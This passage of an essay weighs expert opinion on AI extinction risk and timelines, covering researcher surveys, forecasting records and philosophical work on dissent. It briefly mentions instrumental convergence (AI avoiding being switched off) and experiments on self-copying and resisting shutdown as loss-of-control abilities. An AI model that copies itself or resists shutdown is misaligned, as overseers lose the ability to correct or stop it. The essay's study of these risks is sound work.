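- **What the experts can explain.** A specialist who can state the argument in terms its supporters accept, and then say which step fails, has probably considered it.

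The third item is the most likely to mislead, because people who are interested in a question also tend to believe a particular answer to it. It is still worth checking, especially if some of the people who examined the question began as sceptics.

### What AI researchers say about extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the same kind of survey of AI researchers four times. The first two covered authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Since 2023 the group has invited authors from six leading conferences and journals. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused almost all the questions from the 2016 survey.

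| Survey | Answers analysed | Response rate | Median probability of a disaster such as extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

The 2016 figure comes from a question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with extinction as the example. The later figures come from a question about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. In 2023 the mean answer was 16.2%, far above the median because a minority gave very high probabilities. The fourth survey appeared in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the survey team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, some from people it had invited by mistake. The mean answer in that survey was 18.3%. Across all versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave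 at least 25%.

With a 10% response rate, these figures could in principle be very wrong. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a probability below 10%, only about 5% of all the researchers invited would give 10% or more. Self-selection can be severe in this field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked a similar question before the talks began, gave a mean of 50.5%.

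AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes a good case that nothing so drastic happened in the group's 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the group paid people to take part. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Women were less likely to respond and generally expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher probabilities of disaster, so their lower response rate pulled the survey's estimate down. These checks don't cover the fourth survey, which had a lower response rate. The team that ran it thinks it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places the survey draws on.

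The wording of the question also affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which random groups of researchers got different versions of the extinction question. The median was 5% for a disaster from any AI advance, but 10% for a disaster caused by human inability to control AI. The second can't be more probable than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. The respondents were probably answering with round numbers that came to mind.

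The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said too little is known to estimate it. A survey that reports only percentages would leave out the third group's view.

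### Have the researchers examined the question?

Many respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had hardly considered the social effects of machines smarter than humans. When asked how much they had thought about the subject, only 10.3% said it had been a particular interest. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", which by the survey's own examples means at most a few conversations, gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. This is the best evidence that worried people did not distort the results, but a probability from someone who can barely remember thinking about the subject is not a considered judgement.

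One participant, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, later regretted taking part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaints that the survey asked about extinction without naming a mechanism and was unclear about what the imagined AI could do. AI Impacts itself describes the answers as rough estimates, not reliable forecasts. It values them mainly because they refute the old assumption that nobody who works on AI is worried.

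Severin Field tested experts' knowledge of the arguments more directly in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and how they reacted to common arguments and objections. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to share intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. This idea is a central step in most arguments that AI could cause extinction. Yet 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they may not be able to control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the concepts.

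Lack of concern could cause lack of familiarity as easily as the reverse, because a person who hears an argument once and finds it weak has little reason to learn its vocabulary. So the unconcerned would not necessarily worry if they knew more. An expert may also know the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the name. With only 111 people, the 21% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points even if Field had drawn the sample at random.

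The surveys measure a spread of mostly unconsidered opinions. They fail Miller's first condition, because respondents did not clearly have the same scenario in mind, and there is nothing like his converging evidence for an unprecedented event. They also fall far short of Vickers's threshold. In the December 2024 survey, the 25th percentile was 1%, the median 10% and the 75th percentile 25%. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. This slightly overstates the disagreement, because about three-quarters of the researchers gave at least 1%. Most of them agree that the risk deserves some attention, but they disagree enormously about its size.

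The surprisingly popular method could show whether concern is more common than researchers think, but the extinction questions cover only respondents' own estimates. Respondents could easily also be asked what share of their colleagues would put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. In 2024, 51% of respondents did. If the average prediction were only 30%, that answer would be surprisingly popular.

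### How the four claims score

The serious-risk claim is consistent with surveyed opinion. The median researcher's estimate of 10% is well above "a few per cent", so the claim's supporters don't have to justify departing from a consensus. But they can't rely much on the surveys to dismiss the negligible-risk view, because many of the researchers surveyed have barely thought about the question.

The negligible-risk claim is a dissent, and Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% is a hundred times lower than the survey's 25th percentile. Part of the gap may arise because the claim concerns only extinction, while the survey question also includes permanent disempowerment. A researcher could give 10% to the two together and almost nothing to extinction. LeCun's side can also fairly say that many respondents never examined the arguments, and that people unused to probabilities may write 5% when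 they mean something far smaller. The claim therefore partly passes this test. Field's result counts slightly against it, because the experts who knew the most about the arguments were not the least concerned group.

Surveyed researchers are also far from thinking doom nearly certain, although no AI Impacts question covers exactly that claim. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is nearly certain if someone builds superintelligence with present methods, whereas the researchers were asked for the overall chance of disaster. A researcher who thought there was only a 15% chance of anyone building it that way could give 10% overall and still believe that doom would follow two times in three. To give 10% and think doom nearly certain, she would have to put the chance of anyone building it that way at only about 10% and expect disaster from nothing else. Probably few researchers hold both views,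 so Yudkowsky and Soares are almost surely dissenting from expert opinion. Their defenders can point out that most of Field's experts had never heard of instrumental convergence, which is good evidence that many researchers have not examined the argument. But Hinton and Dario Amodei know the arguments well and give much lower figures, though again for the overall risk.

The same weakness in expert opinion therefore gives some support to both extreme claims. It should not raise the odds on either by much, because it supports them about equally and at most one can be right about how dangerous such systems would be. Doubling the odds on either claim would be generous.

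The short-timelines claim scores better. In December 2024 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That is about a decade later than the claim requires, but the survey's standard is also higher because it includes physical work. For automating every occupation, the date was 2098. According to Portfolio, the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap, and such different answers to similar questions suggest that researchers had no settled view to dissent from. The forecasts also predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026.

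A newer poll had very different results. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said artificial general intelligence already exists, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% in three to five years, about two-thirds in total. Under the poll's definition, though, such a system only has to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-educated person, which is less than nearly all intellectual work, and 52% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. A small poll with an easier definition can't establish that researchers now accept short timelines, but it casts doubt on whether the claim still departs much from expert opinion. The December 2024 survey is too old to settle the matter.

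## When no expert community is responsible for the question

When no expert community is responsible for a question, a dissenter may have no real consensus to depart from. A community is responsible for a question if its recognised job is to answer it and its members gain or lose standing by how well they do so. Meteorologists, for example, are responsible for predicting tomorrow's weather. Many AI researchers may have thought little about extinction because it isn't their job. Their employers pay them to build and study AI systems, and nobody would promote or dismiss a researcher over her estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

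Some questions belong to no field. For example, nobody has the job of predicting what people in 2300 will consider our worst moral mistake. A dissenter can check for this by asking whether any employer pays people to answer the question, whether any course trains people to answer it, and whether people who answer it wrongly face consequences. The last test matters most, since many commentators earn a living from predictions that nobody later checks.

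In other cases, several fields each cover part of the question. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, discusses the COVID-19 lockdowns of spring 2020. Epidemiologists could estimate how a lockdown would affect infections, but lockdowns also cost people income and made some who lived alone depressed. Weighing these harms against each other required value judgements, so even if epidemiologists had all agreed, they could not have given an expert opinion on whether a lockdown was right overall. To check for this problem, a reader can list the sub-questions, name the field that covers each, and look for anyone responsible for combining the answers.

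A field may also exist but consist mostly of people who joined because they already accepted its conclusion. Almost everyone who becomes an astrologer already believes in astrology, so astrologers' agreement that it works is very little evidence that it does. A dissenter should ask whether someone who had reached the opposite conclusion would have joined the field, found funding and stayed. This check is easy to abuse. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, thinks outsiders may disregard astrology, but he warns that researchers are often unduly dismissive of work they don't do themselves.

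### Karnofsky on AI forecasting

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (September 2021) makes the leading argument that AI forecasting has no experts. Karnofsky, then joint head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He argued that these figures contradicted no expert consensus, because no field studied the question.

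The question draws on many disciplines. Estimating the cost of training an AI model as big as a human brain takes knowledge of both AI and neuroscience. Judging whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year takes knowledge of growth economics and economic history. Karnofsky particularly objected to relying on AI researchers alone, which he compared to asking solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. The researchers have some of the relevant knowledge, but building a technology differs from forecasting it. He also doubted that the subject would suit a university department, since it has more in common with predicting an election than with explaining how governments behave.

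Open Philanthropy produced technical reports on many parts of Karnofsky’s argument about AI timelines and asked outside specialists to review them. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, credible experts had reviewed all but two. The reviews are reassuring about the individual parts, but an economist who approves the economics can't vouch for the neuroscience or for how Karnofsky combined the two.

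Karnofsky agreed with sceptics that the discussion was "small, homogeneous and insular", but not that people should ignore it until a mature field had formed and reached a consensus. Transformative AI might arrive before the field did, and anyone who always waits for a consensus will never be among the first to notice an important problem. These are reasons to act on the forecast, but they don't make it more likely to be true. He also argued that the more attention the forecast receives, the more likely someone is to find any flaw in it, and this does bear on its truth. The forecast is much better known in 2026 than in 2021, and its critics have not agreed on a fatal flaw, which counts modestly in its favour.

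### What has changed since 2021

Several bodies now have the job of assessing AI risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written with help from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, supplied part of the secretariat. The report also uses forecasts from the OECD and from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and experienced forecasters. The group is hard to dismiss as insular, because its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton as well as Arvind Narayanan and Daron Acemoglu, who doubt many dramatic claims about AI.

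The United Nations has its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and are independent of any government, institution or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, and its next annual report should be ready for a meeting in May 2027. The panel and the international report are not fully independent of each other, since Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

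These groups meet only half the definition of a responsible expert community. Their recognised job is to assess the risk, but no panel member will lose their position for misjudging the chance of a catastrophe decades away. Bengio and colleagues describe the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control over AI as uncertain.

The research is also immature. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries offered enough support for a common, clear definition of "loss of control". Without such a definition, researchers can hardly agree on how probable it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on abilities that could contribute to loss of control, such as copying oneself to other computers and resisting shutdown. It treats the results as early evidence about those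 abilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

### Competence in the neighbouring field

When a question spans several fields, experts in one may overestimate their grasp of the others and pass judgement where they lack competence. Ballantyne calls this epistemic trespassing. For example, Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers tested the idea and found no such effect, he accused them of fraud and carelessness.

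Ballantyne holds that an expert needs both enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Some questions are "hybridized", meaning that answering them takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. Explaining the dinosaurs' extinction, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. When several fields are still debating a question, a trespasser would rarely be right to say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, or that his own evidence already settles the matter.

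Psychologists have found that good thinking in one subject often doesn't carry over to another. Brazilian children who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street failed at similar sums on paper. In another study, researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number, because adding the figures had worked on other problems. Trained scientists may do better than children, but a scientist who enters a new field usually has no record there to show whether her skills have carried over.

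Ballantyne's remedies are to learn the other field, to answer only one's own part of the question, or to work with people who know the rest. An expert can keep to her own part by making a conditional claim. Bengio and colleagues report that economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. Economists can't show from economics alone that AI will do this, but they can say what would happen to wages if it did.

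Some writers think Ballantyne is too strict. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than philosophers have recognised, though they still need good judgement about whom to defer to and how. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises the question of who gets to draw the boundaries of expertise. A profession could claim a subject it doesn't understand well and then treat its critics as intruders.

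Anyone with an opinion on the whole question of AI catastrophe has to judge some matters outside their own field. A computer scientist who predicts how governments will respond to dangerous AI has left her field, and so has an economist who predicts what AI will be able to do. Since this applies to everyone in the debate, the fact that an opponent has left his field is almost no evidence about whether he is right. It is more informative to ask whether he has shown his argument to people who know the parts he doesn't, and what he changed afterwards.

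### Who might count as an expert on AI catastrophe

Four groups have a reasonable claim to be consulted.

| Group | What its members know | What they often lack | What draws or admits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How AI systems learn and fail | Training in forecasting, politics and economics | Interest in building or studying AI |
| Safety researchers | Arguments and experiments about controlling AI | Colleagues who reject the main argument | Often, prior concern about the risk |
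| Generalist forecasters | Base rates and the use of probabilities | Technical knowledge, and a record on distant events | Interest in forecasting, and for the top ranks a record of accuracy |
| Social scientists | How economies and institutions respond to technology | Technical knowledge of what AI may become | Interest in other questions |

None of these groups covers the whole subject. Safety researchers have probably thought most about whether training can give an AI system reliable goals, but a catastrophe also depends on how quickly people hand power to such systems. Economists know more about that. *My AI Opinions* summarizes their main message as "spreading AI through an economy is very hard", but still gives a 50% chance that it takes less than ten years. Forecasters may be best at combining the pieces, if their accuracy on short-term questions extends to long-term ones.

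A common objection to relying on safety researchers is that they entered the field because they were already worried. Many surely did, and this could greatly inflate their apparent agreement. Suppose 1,000 machine-learning researchers consider the argument for AI risk and 270 find it convincing. If 100 of the 1,000 then move into safety research, 90 of them from the convinced group, a survey of safety researchers will show 90% agreement, even though only 27% of those who considered the argument accepted it. The result could just as easily be 90% if 600 had been convinced, so the survey is weak evidence of how persuasive the argument is to people who examine it.

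Defenders of the field reply that most specialists choose subjects they think important, and that nobody discounts cancer research because cancer researchers think cancer matters. But a cancer researcher can care about the disease without having a view on whether a particular drug works, whereas people often go into AI safety because they already hold the belief in dispute.

A reliable method can overcome this kind of selection. Astronomers who search for dangerous asteroids presumably worry about them more than most people do. Yet they calculated the orbits of the large asteroids they know of and reported that none has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next hundred years. AI safety researchers have no similar calculation to correct their expectations.

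Long reflection doesn't solve the problem either. Lackey points out in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that the more insular a community is, the more likely its members are to keep their beliefs after careful reflection. They judge those beliefs by standards they learned from the community.

Selection affects the other groups too. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone may well decide against a career building it, which would lower the average level of worry among machine-learning researchers. Funders can also shape a field. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a critic asks whether, before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy ever gave real power over its grants to people whose median timelines were under 30 years, or who put the chance of ruin above 10%. If it never did, its money may have made the safety field less alarmed.

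This selection is much weaker among people who were prominent before they took up the question. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio later became alarmed about AI risk, but LeCun did not. Three people are far too few to settle the question. A study of what randomly chosen researchers believed before and after they examined the arguments would be much better evidence than a poll of safety researchers.

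### What to fall back on

When no experts are responsible for a question, a dissenter has one less reason to defer, but that is no reason to trust his own judgement. Questions often lack experts because data are scarce and nobody finds out who was right, and these problems make his judgement worse too.

If nobody specialises in drugs like the one he thinks is 70% likely to damage the liver, he should still consider other evidence rather than simply return to 70%. He may know that 5% of new drugs harm the liver, and a toxicologist who works on other compounds may put this drug's risk at 15%. If he has no reason to think any of the three figures is more reliable than the others, he can average them, which gives 30%. Lackey favours treating experts as advisers, whose testimony a person weighs with other evidence, over treating them as authorities, whose word replaces it. Her approach suits the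 toxicologist, who has relevant knowledge but doesn't specialise in this kind of drug.

Base rates are harder to choose for events that have never happened. One of the reports behind Karnofsky's forecast considered only how long people had been trying to build transformative AI, how much they had invested, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. The simplest formula of this kind is Laplace's rule of succession. After n years without success, it gives the chance of success within the next m years as

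m / (n + m + 1)

AI research began in 1956, so in 2021 the rule gave a chance of 15/(65 + 15 + 1), or about 19%, by 2036. The report's central estimate was 8%. The same history of failure can therefore support estimates that differ by more than a factor of two, depending on the forecaster's starting assumptions.

Being very uncertain doesn't mean answering 50% to every question. Karnofsky spread about two-thirds of his probability over the decades up to 2100, and left about a one-in-three chance that transformative AI would arrive later or never. Averaging estimates needs care when probabilities are small, because one high estimate outweighs a very low one, as happened with LeCun's 0.01%. Averaging could make almost any imagined disaster look likely, so the higher estimate deserves much weight only if a good argument supports it.

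Fileva adds that when experts disagree, a layperson should at least avoid options that none of them would endorse. This rule helps a patient reject bloodletting, but it helps much less with AI because each of the four claims has at least one well-informed defender.

### What this means for the four claims

The serious-risk claim still has support if a sceptic entirely discounts safety researchers, its most committed supporters. The median machine-learning researcher surveyed also gives a probability above a few per cent. That figure is weak support because those researchers aren't responsible for the question either, but the claim requires only a low probability.

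Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim, which Ballantyne allows, so they needn't predict whether anyone will build superintelligence. Their claim still depends on how machines that nobody has built would behave and whether people could contain them. No field has an established method for answering these questions. There are therefore no experts whose disagreement could count against near-certain doom, but it is very hard to justify being almost sure of anything without such a method.

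The negligible-risk claim has the same difficulty. LeCun's knowledge of neural networks is directly relevant to what future systems will be able to do. But to put the chance of catastrophe below 0.01%, he must also be confident that no government or criminal group will cause one by misusing AI, and expertise in machine learning doesn't qualify anyone to judge that.

The short-timelines claim does better, because the bodies that now assess AI progress don't reject it. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Economists' warnings about slow adoption don't contradict the claim either, because it is about when the technology will exist, not when businesses will use it. But "probably" means more than 50%, and the lack of an opposing consensus can't justify a probability that high. One forecaster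 in *Broad timelines* gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated in less than five years, and thinks deferring to other experts would not lengthen this estimate by much. That is reasonable only if the forecaster has good evidence about AI progress that the other experts lack or have misread.

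## Giving a specific account of the experts' error

Anyone who thinks experts have missed or misread evidence should be able to say what the experts got wrong and why. The test is to give this explanation, called an account of error, before dissenting. The account must be specific to the question and possible to prove false.

The man who thinks a drug 70% likely to damage the liver could say that the specialists, who put the risk at 10%, are complacent, but that would be hard to disprove. Suppose he says instead that the trials excluded heavy drinkers, and that the drug mainly harms people who drink. Anyone can look up who took part in the trials. If he is right, hospitals should also find more liver damage among drinkers who take the drug than among drinkers who don't. If they find no difference, he no longer has an explanation for the specialists' error and should move most of the way back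 to 10%.

### Working out what else the account implies

Yudkowsky's example is the American infants who died of liver damage while Omegaven, an intravenous food that could have saved them, was illegal to sell across state lines. He blames badly designed incentives throughout the health system. For comparison, he considers a much simpler theory, that parents don't care about their babies and only pretend to grieve. This would explain the deaths, since parents who cared would presumably have demanded a better system. It also implies that few parents would go to great lengths to save a sick child. But in fact some drove for hours every month to buy Omegaven from Boston Children's Hospital and take it home to another state.

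The parents who made the trip were probably unusually devoted, so they don't show how much the average parent cared. A stricter check would measure what share of the parents who knew about Omegaven and could afford to travel went to get it. Even so, the theory led to a prediction about something other than the deaths it was meant to explain, and the available evidence goes against that prediction.

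Yudkowsky's *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* (2017) also recommends considering other explanations of the same observation and noticing when an explanation feels stretched. The first habit is more useful, because partisans rarely find their own theories stretched. Yudkowsky adds that the amount of failure to explain is limited. If bad incentives account for most of the deaths, parents' callousness can account for only the rest.

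Yudkowsky's lost bet against the Higgs boson shows how an account of the experts' error can go wrong. He had read diatribes against string theory, a speculative branch of physics, and concluded that theorists might not be able to predict a new kind of particle. But the prediction of the Higgs boson didn't rest on string theory. He warns that a careless critic can always blame "the broken academic system" in this way. A critic who finds dysfunction everywhere can't use it to tell whether a particular group of experts is wrong.

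### Frances on explaining away a majority

In *Is it Rational to Reject Expert Consensus?* (2020), Bryan Frances asks whether philosophers can reasonably keep a view after learning that specialists on the topic reject it by at least four to one. He considers only topics with hundreds of specialists, so that the ratio is meaningful. A 2009 survey of philosophers gives an idea of how common such views are. On free will, 59% accepted compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier causes fix everything they do. Another 14% thought that free will exists but is incompatible with such causes, and 12% that nobody has free will.

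Frances describes three ways a philosopher might keep a minority view. In the "No-process way", she says disagreement is normal in philosophy and gives the survey no more thought. He objects that rejection by four to one is excellent evidence that the arguments go against her, so she has no good reason to ignore it.

In the "Moorean way", named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, a dissenter decides that her view is better supported than the premises of any argument against it. She concludes that one of the premises must be false, even if she can't say which. This is a reasonable reply to a clever "proof" that the positive whole numbers add up to −1/12, but hardly any minority view in philosophy is secure enough to justify this reply.

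In the "Explanation way", a dissenter attributes the majority's opinion to something other than her own mistake. Frances lists five such explanations and doubts that any of them is often true.

| | Explanation | Why Frances doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | I have conclusive evidence that most other specialists lack, have misjudged, or had to weigh against misleading evidence. | This happens occasionally, but he knows of no reason to think it happens often. |
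| E2 | The greatest experts on the question mostly agree with me. | About 70–80% of them would have to accept a view that only 15–20% of specialists hold, and opinions within a specialism seldom differ so much. |
| E3 | Most specialists who seem to reject my view don't really reject it. | Philosophers do defend positions they only half believe, but many sincerely disbelieve views this unpopular. |
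| E4 | A bias or selection effect has badly distorted the specialists' judgement of the evidence. | The bias would have to be strong enough to produce a four-to-one majority against the evidence. |
| E5 | On this question I am better placed than almost all the specialists who disagree. | This is often true in comparison with philosophers generally, but many of the specialists have studied the question for just as long. |

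Frances also thinks that most philosophers are in a position to know all this, so that believing one of the explanations is usually unreasonable as well as mistaken. To reasonably believe that the specialists are biased (E4), a philosopher normally needs evidence beyond her own view and the survey result. Otherwise she is inferring their bias from their disagreement with her.

He allows that keeping the view can be a sensible step even when the explanation is bad. In his example, a man hears a bump in the night and decides, without good reason, that an intruder is either upstairs or downstairs. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and concludes that the intruder is downstairs. His inference is correct, but his conclusion is no better supported than the belief he started from. Similarly, a philosopher who was already convinced that she had conclusive evidence can consistently keep her view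 when she sees the survey. This is one reason dissenters can be coherent and still have almost no support for their view.

Much of this rests on Frances's experience of his profession. He admits that the frequency of E5 is an empirical matter that he doesn't know how to measure, and that he has no argument for his impression that philosophers rarely have good reason to believe E4. But he does argue that E4 is rarely true.

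### When bias is common in a field

Frances imagines ten average philosophers who hold 30 different minority views between them, and supposes that bias explains the majority's opinion on half of these. The evidence then supports the ten in 15 cases, but it also follows that philosophers often misjudge evidence that is available to all of them. Since the ten belong to the same profession, there is no reason to expect that they judged it any better. Frances concludes that the more often bias misleads a field, the less often its members' minority views can be reasonable.

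A simple model supports part of this. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that specialists always split 80 to 20, and that bias puts the majority on the wrong side of a share b of the questions. The probability that an average specialist judges a question correctly is

0.8 × (1 − b) + 0.2 × b = 0.8 − 0.6b

She is right 77% of the time if b is 5%, but only half the time if b is 50%. A minority view is right whenever the majority is wrong, so its chance of being right is b, which rises from 5% to 50%. Minority views are therefore true more often in the more biased field, but the people who hold them have less reason to trust their own judgement, and even when b is 50% they should be undecided.

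Most questions in philosophy have more than two possible answers, which makes any one minority view less likely to be right. If compatibilism is false, people who believe in another kind of free will and people who deny free will still can't both be right.

The argument is strongest in a field like philosophy, where specialists have similar training and can check their conclusions only by doing more philosophy. It is weaker against an outsider, who never had the training that may have biased the specialists, though she may have other biases. It is also weaker where researchers get independent checks on their work. If trials keep confirming a medical researcher's predictions, she has a reason to trust her judgement that doesn't depend on how good her colleagues are. Bias can also be narrow, as a manufacturer's money might distort what toxicologists think of one drug without making them worse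 at judging others.

In *Reason Trumps All*, David Klier replies to Frances that the experts in the minority may be the ones who have noticed the bias. He cites a finding that extraversion, rather than expertise, was the main predictor of whether people accepted compatibilism. Someone could at least look for this bias among specialists. But Klier also argues that experts may disregard a consensus because Frances shows only that explaining it away is usually irrational. This doesn't follow, because the existence of exceptions gives experts no reason to expect that their own case is one.

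The finding would be of little use to an introverted opponent of compatibilism anyway, because personality might explain her opinion as well as her colleagues'. Lewis asks anyone who debunks experts, "How are you better?" Showing that experts have a poor record of prediction doesn't help a dissenter whose own record is no better. If ideology biases economists, it probably biases amateurs too, and amateurs know less economics. Drug companies have bad incentives, but they still profit by finding drugs that work, so they may be more reliable than a well-read layperson with no incentives. Someone who discredits professional philosophers on consciousness still has to answer the intelligent people outside universities who have thought hard about it and disagree with her.

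### What an account is worth

Lewis also observes that most crackpots can explain why the mainstream rejects them. So an account of the experts' error is good evidence only if dissenters could rarely give a similar one when the experts are right.

Suppose that a certain kind of consensus is wrong 5% of the time, and a dissenter offers a vague account of the experts' error, such as that the field is closed-minded. People could plausibly say this in 80% of the cases where the experts are wrong, but also in 40% of the cases where they are right. Out of 2,000 consensuses, 100 are wrong and 1,900 are right, so people could plausibly say it about 80 of the wrong ones and 760 of the right ones. The account therefore raises the chance that the experts are wrong from 5% to 80/840, or about 10%.

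Now suppose the account is so specific that dissenters could give it in only 5% of the cases where the experts are right. Dissenters could then give it against 80 wrong consensuses and 95 right ones, so the chance that the experts are wrong is 80/175, or about 46%. The likelihood ratio rises from 2 to 16 entirely because the account is harder to give when the experts are right. A dissenter who looks for an account this specific and can't find one should lower the chance that the experts are wrong from 5% to about 1%.

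Nobody has measured these percentages, but a dissenter can get some idea of the second by trying her account on consensuses that she accepts. Astronomers and vaccine researchers depend on grants too, so pointing out this dependence does little to show that any particular group is wrong. Saying that nobody would gain by correcting the error does equally little, unless she can show why that is true here and not in most other fields. Few drugs have trials that left out the people most likely to be harmed, so pointing out such an omission does more to show that the experts are wrong about a particular drug.

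The result also depends on how often the experts are wrong to begin with. In a comment on the last chapter of Yudkowsky's book, a critic complained that his method at best estimates how likely society is to overlook a good idea. Someone deciding whether to act on an idea needs to know how likely an overlooked idea is to be good, which depends on how many bad ideas look equally promising. In a field where only 1 consensus in 200 is wrong, the specific account would raise the chance of error to just 7%.

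Accounts of bias have another limit. Showing that toxicologists are biased, like showing that they never examined the drug, only gives a patient less reason to defer to them. Identifying an actual mistake can also show whether their estimate is too high or too low.

### How the two sides explain each other's views on AI

People who worry about AI catastrophe and people who don't each have explanations for why the other side is mistaken. The table lists four common ones, each with a prediction that would help to test it.

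| Who gives it | Account | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Worried people | Sceptics haven't engaged with the arguments. | Sceptics who study the arguments will become more worried. |
| Worried people | Sceptics fail to extrapolate trends. | Sceptics will underestimate AI progress. |
| Sceptics | Worried people rely on long chains of abstract reasoning. | People who trust such reasoning will make worse forecasts on other subjects too. |
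| Sceptics | Worried people are prone to apocalyptic thinking. | They will expect doom from other causes as well, and good news won't reassure them. |

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 test of the first account. The test brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction), and 11 worried experts. They read, made forecasts and debated for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and afterwards each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The median sceptic's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's median went from 25% to 20%. Lack of engagement therefore doesn't explain these sceptics' views. It could still explain the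 views of AI researchers who have hardly thought about the question.

The second account has done better. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in a forecasting tournament on several global risks and the technologies behind them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress, while the experts had given 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

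Experts' later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, but he concluded that his own forecasts had been too slow as well.

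People who extrapolate trends have also made at least one bold prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, they had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. This is impressive, but people remember predictions that came true better than ones that didn't.

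Not everyone underestimated AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a forecasting survey for 2025, in which the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on public attention to AI. People who answer such a survey probably follow AI closely, so their success fits the view that other forecasters were ignoring available trends.

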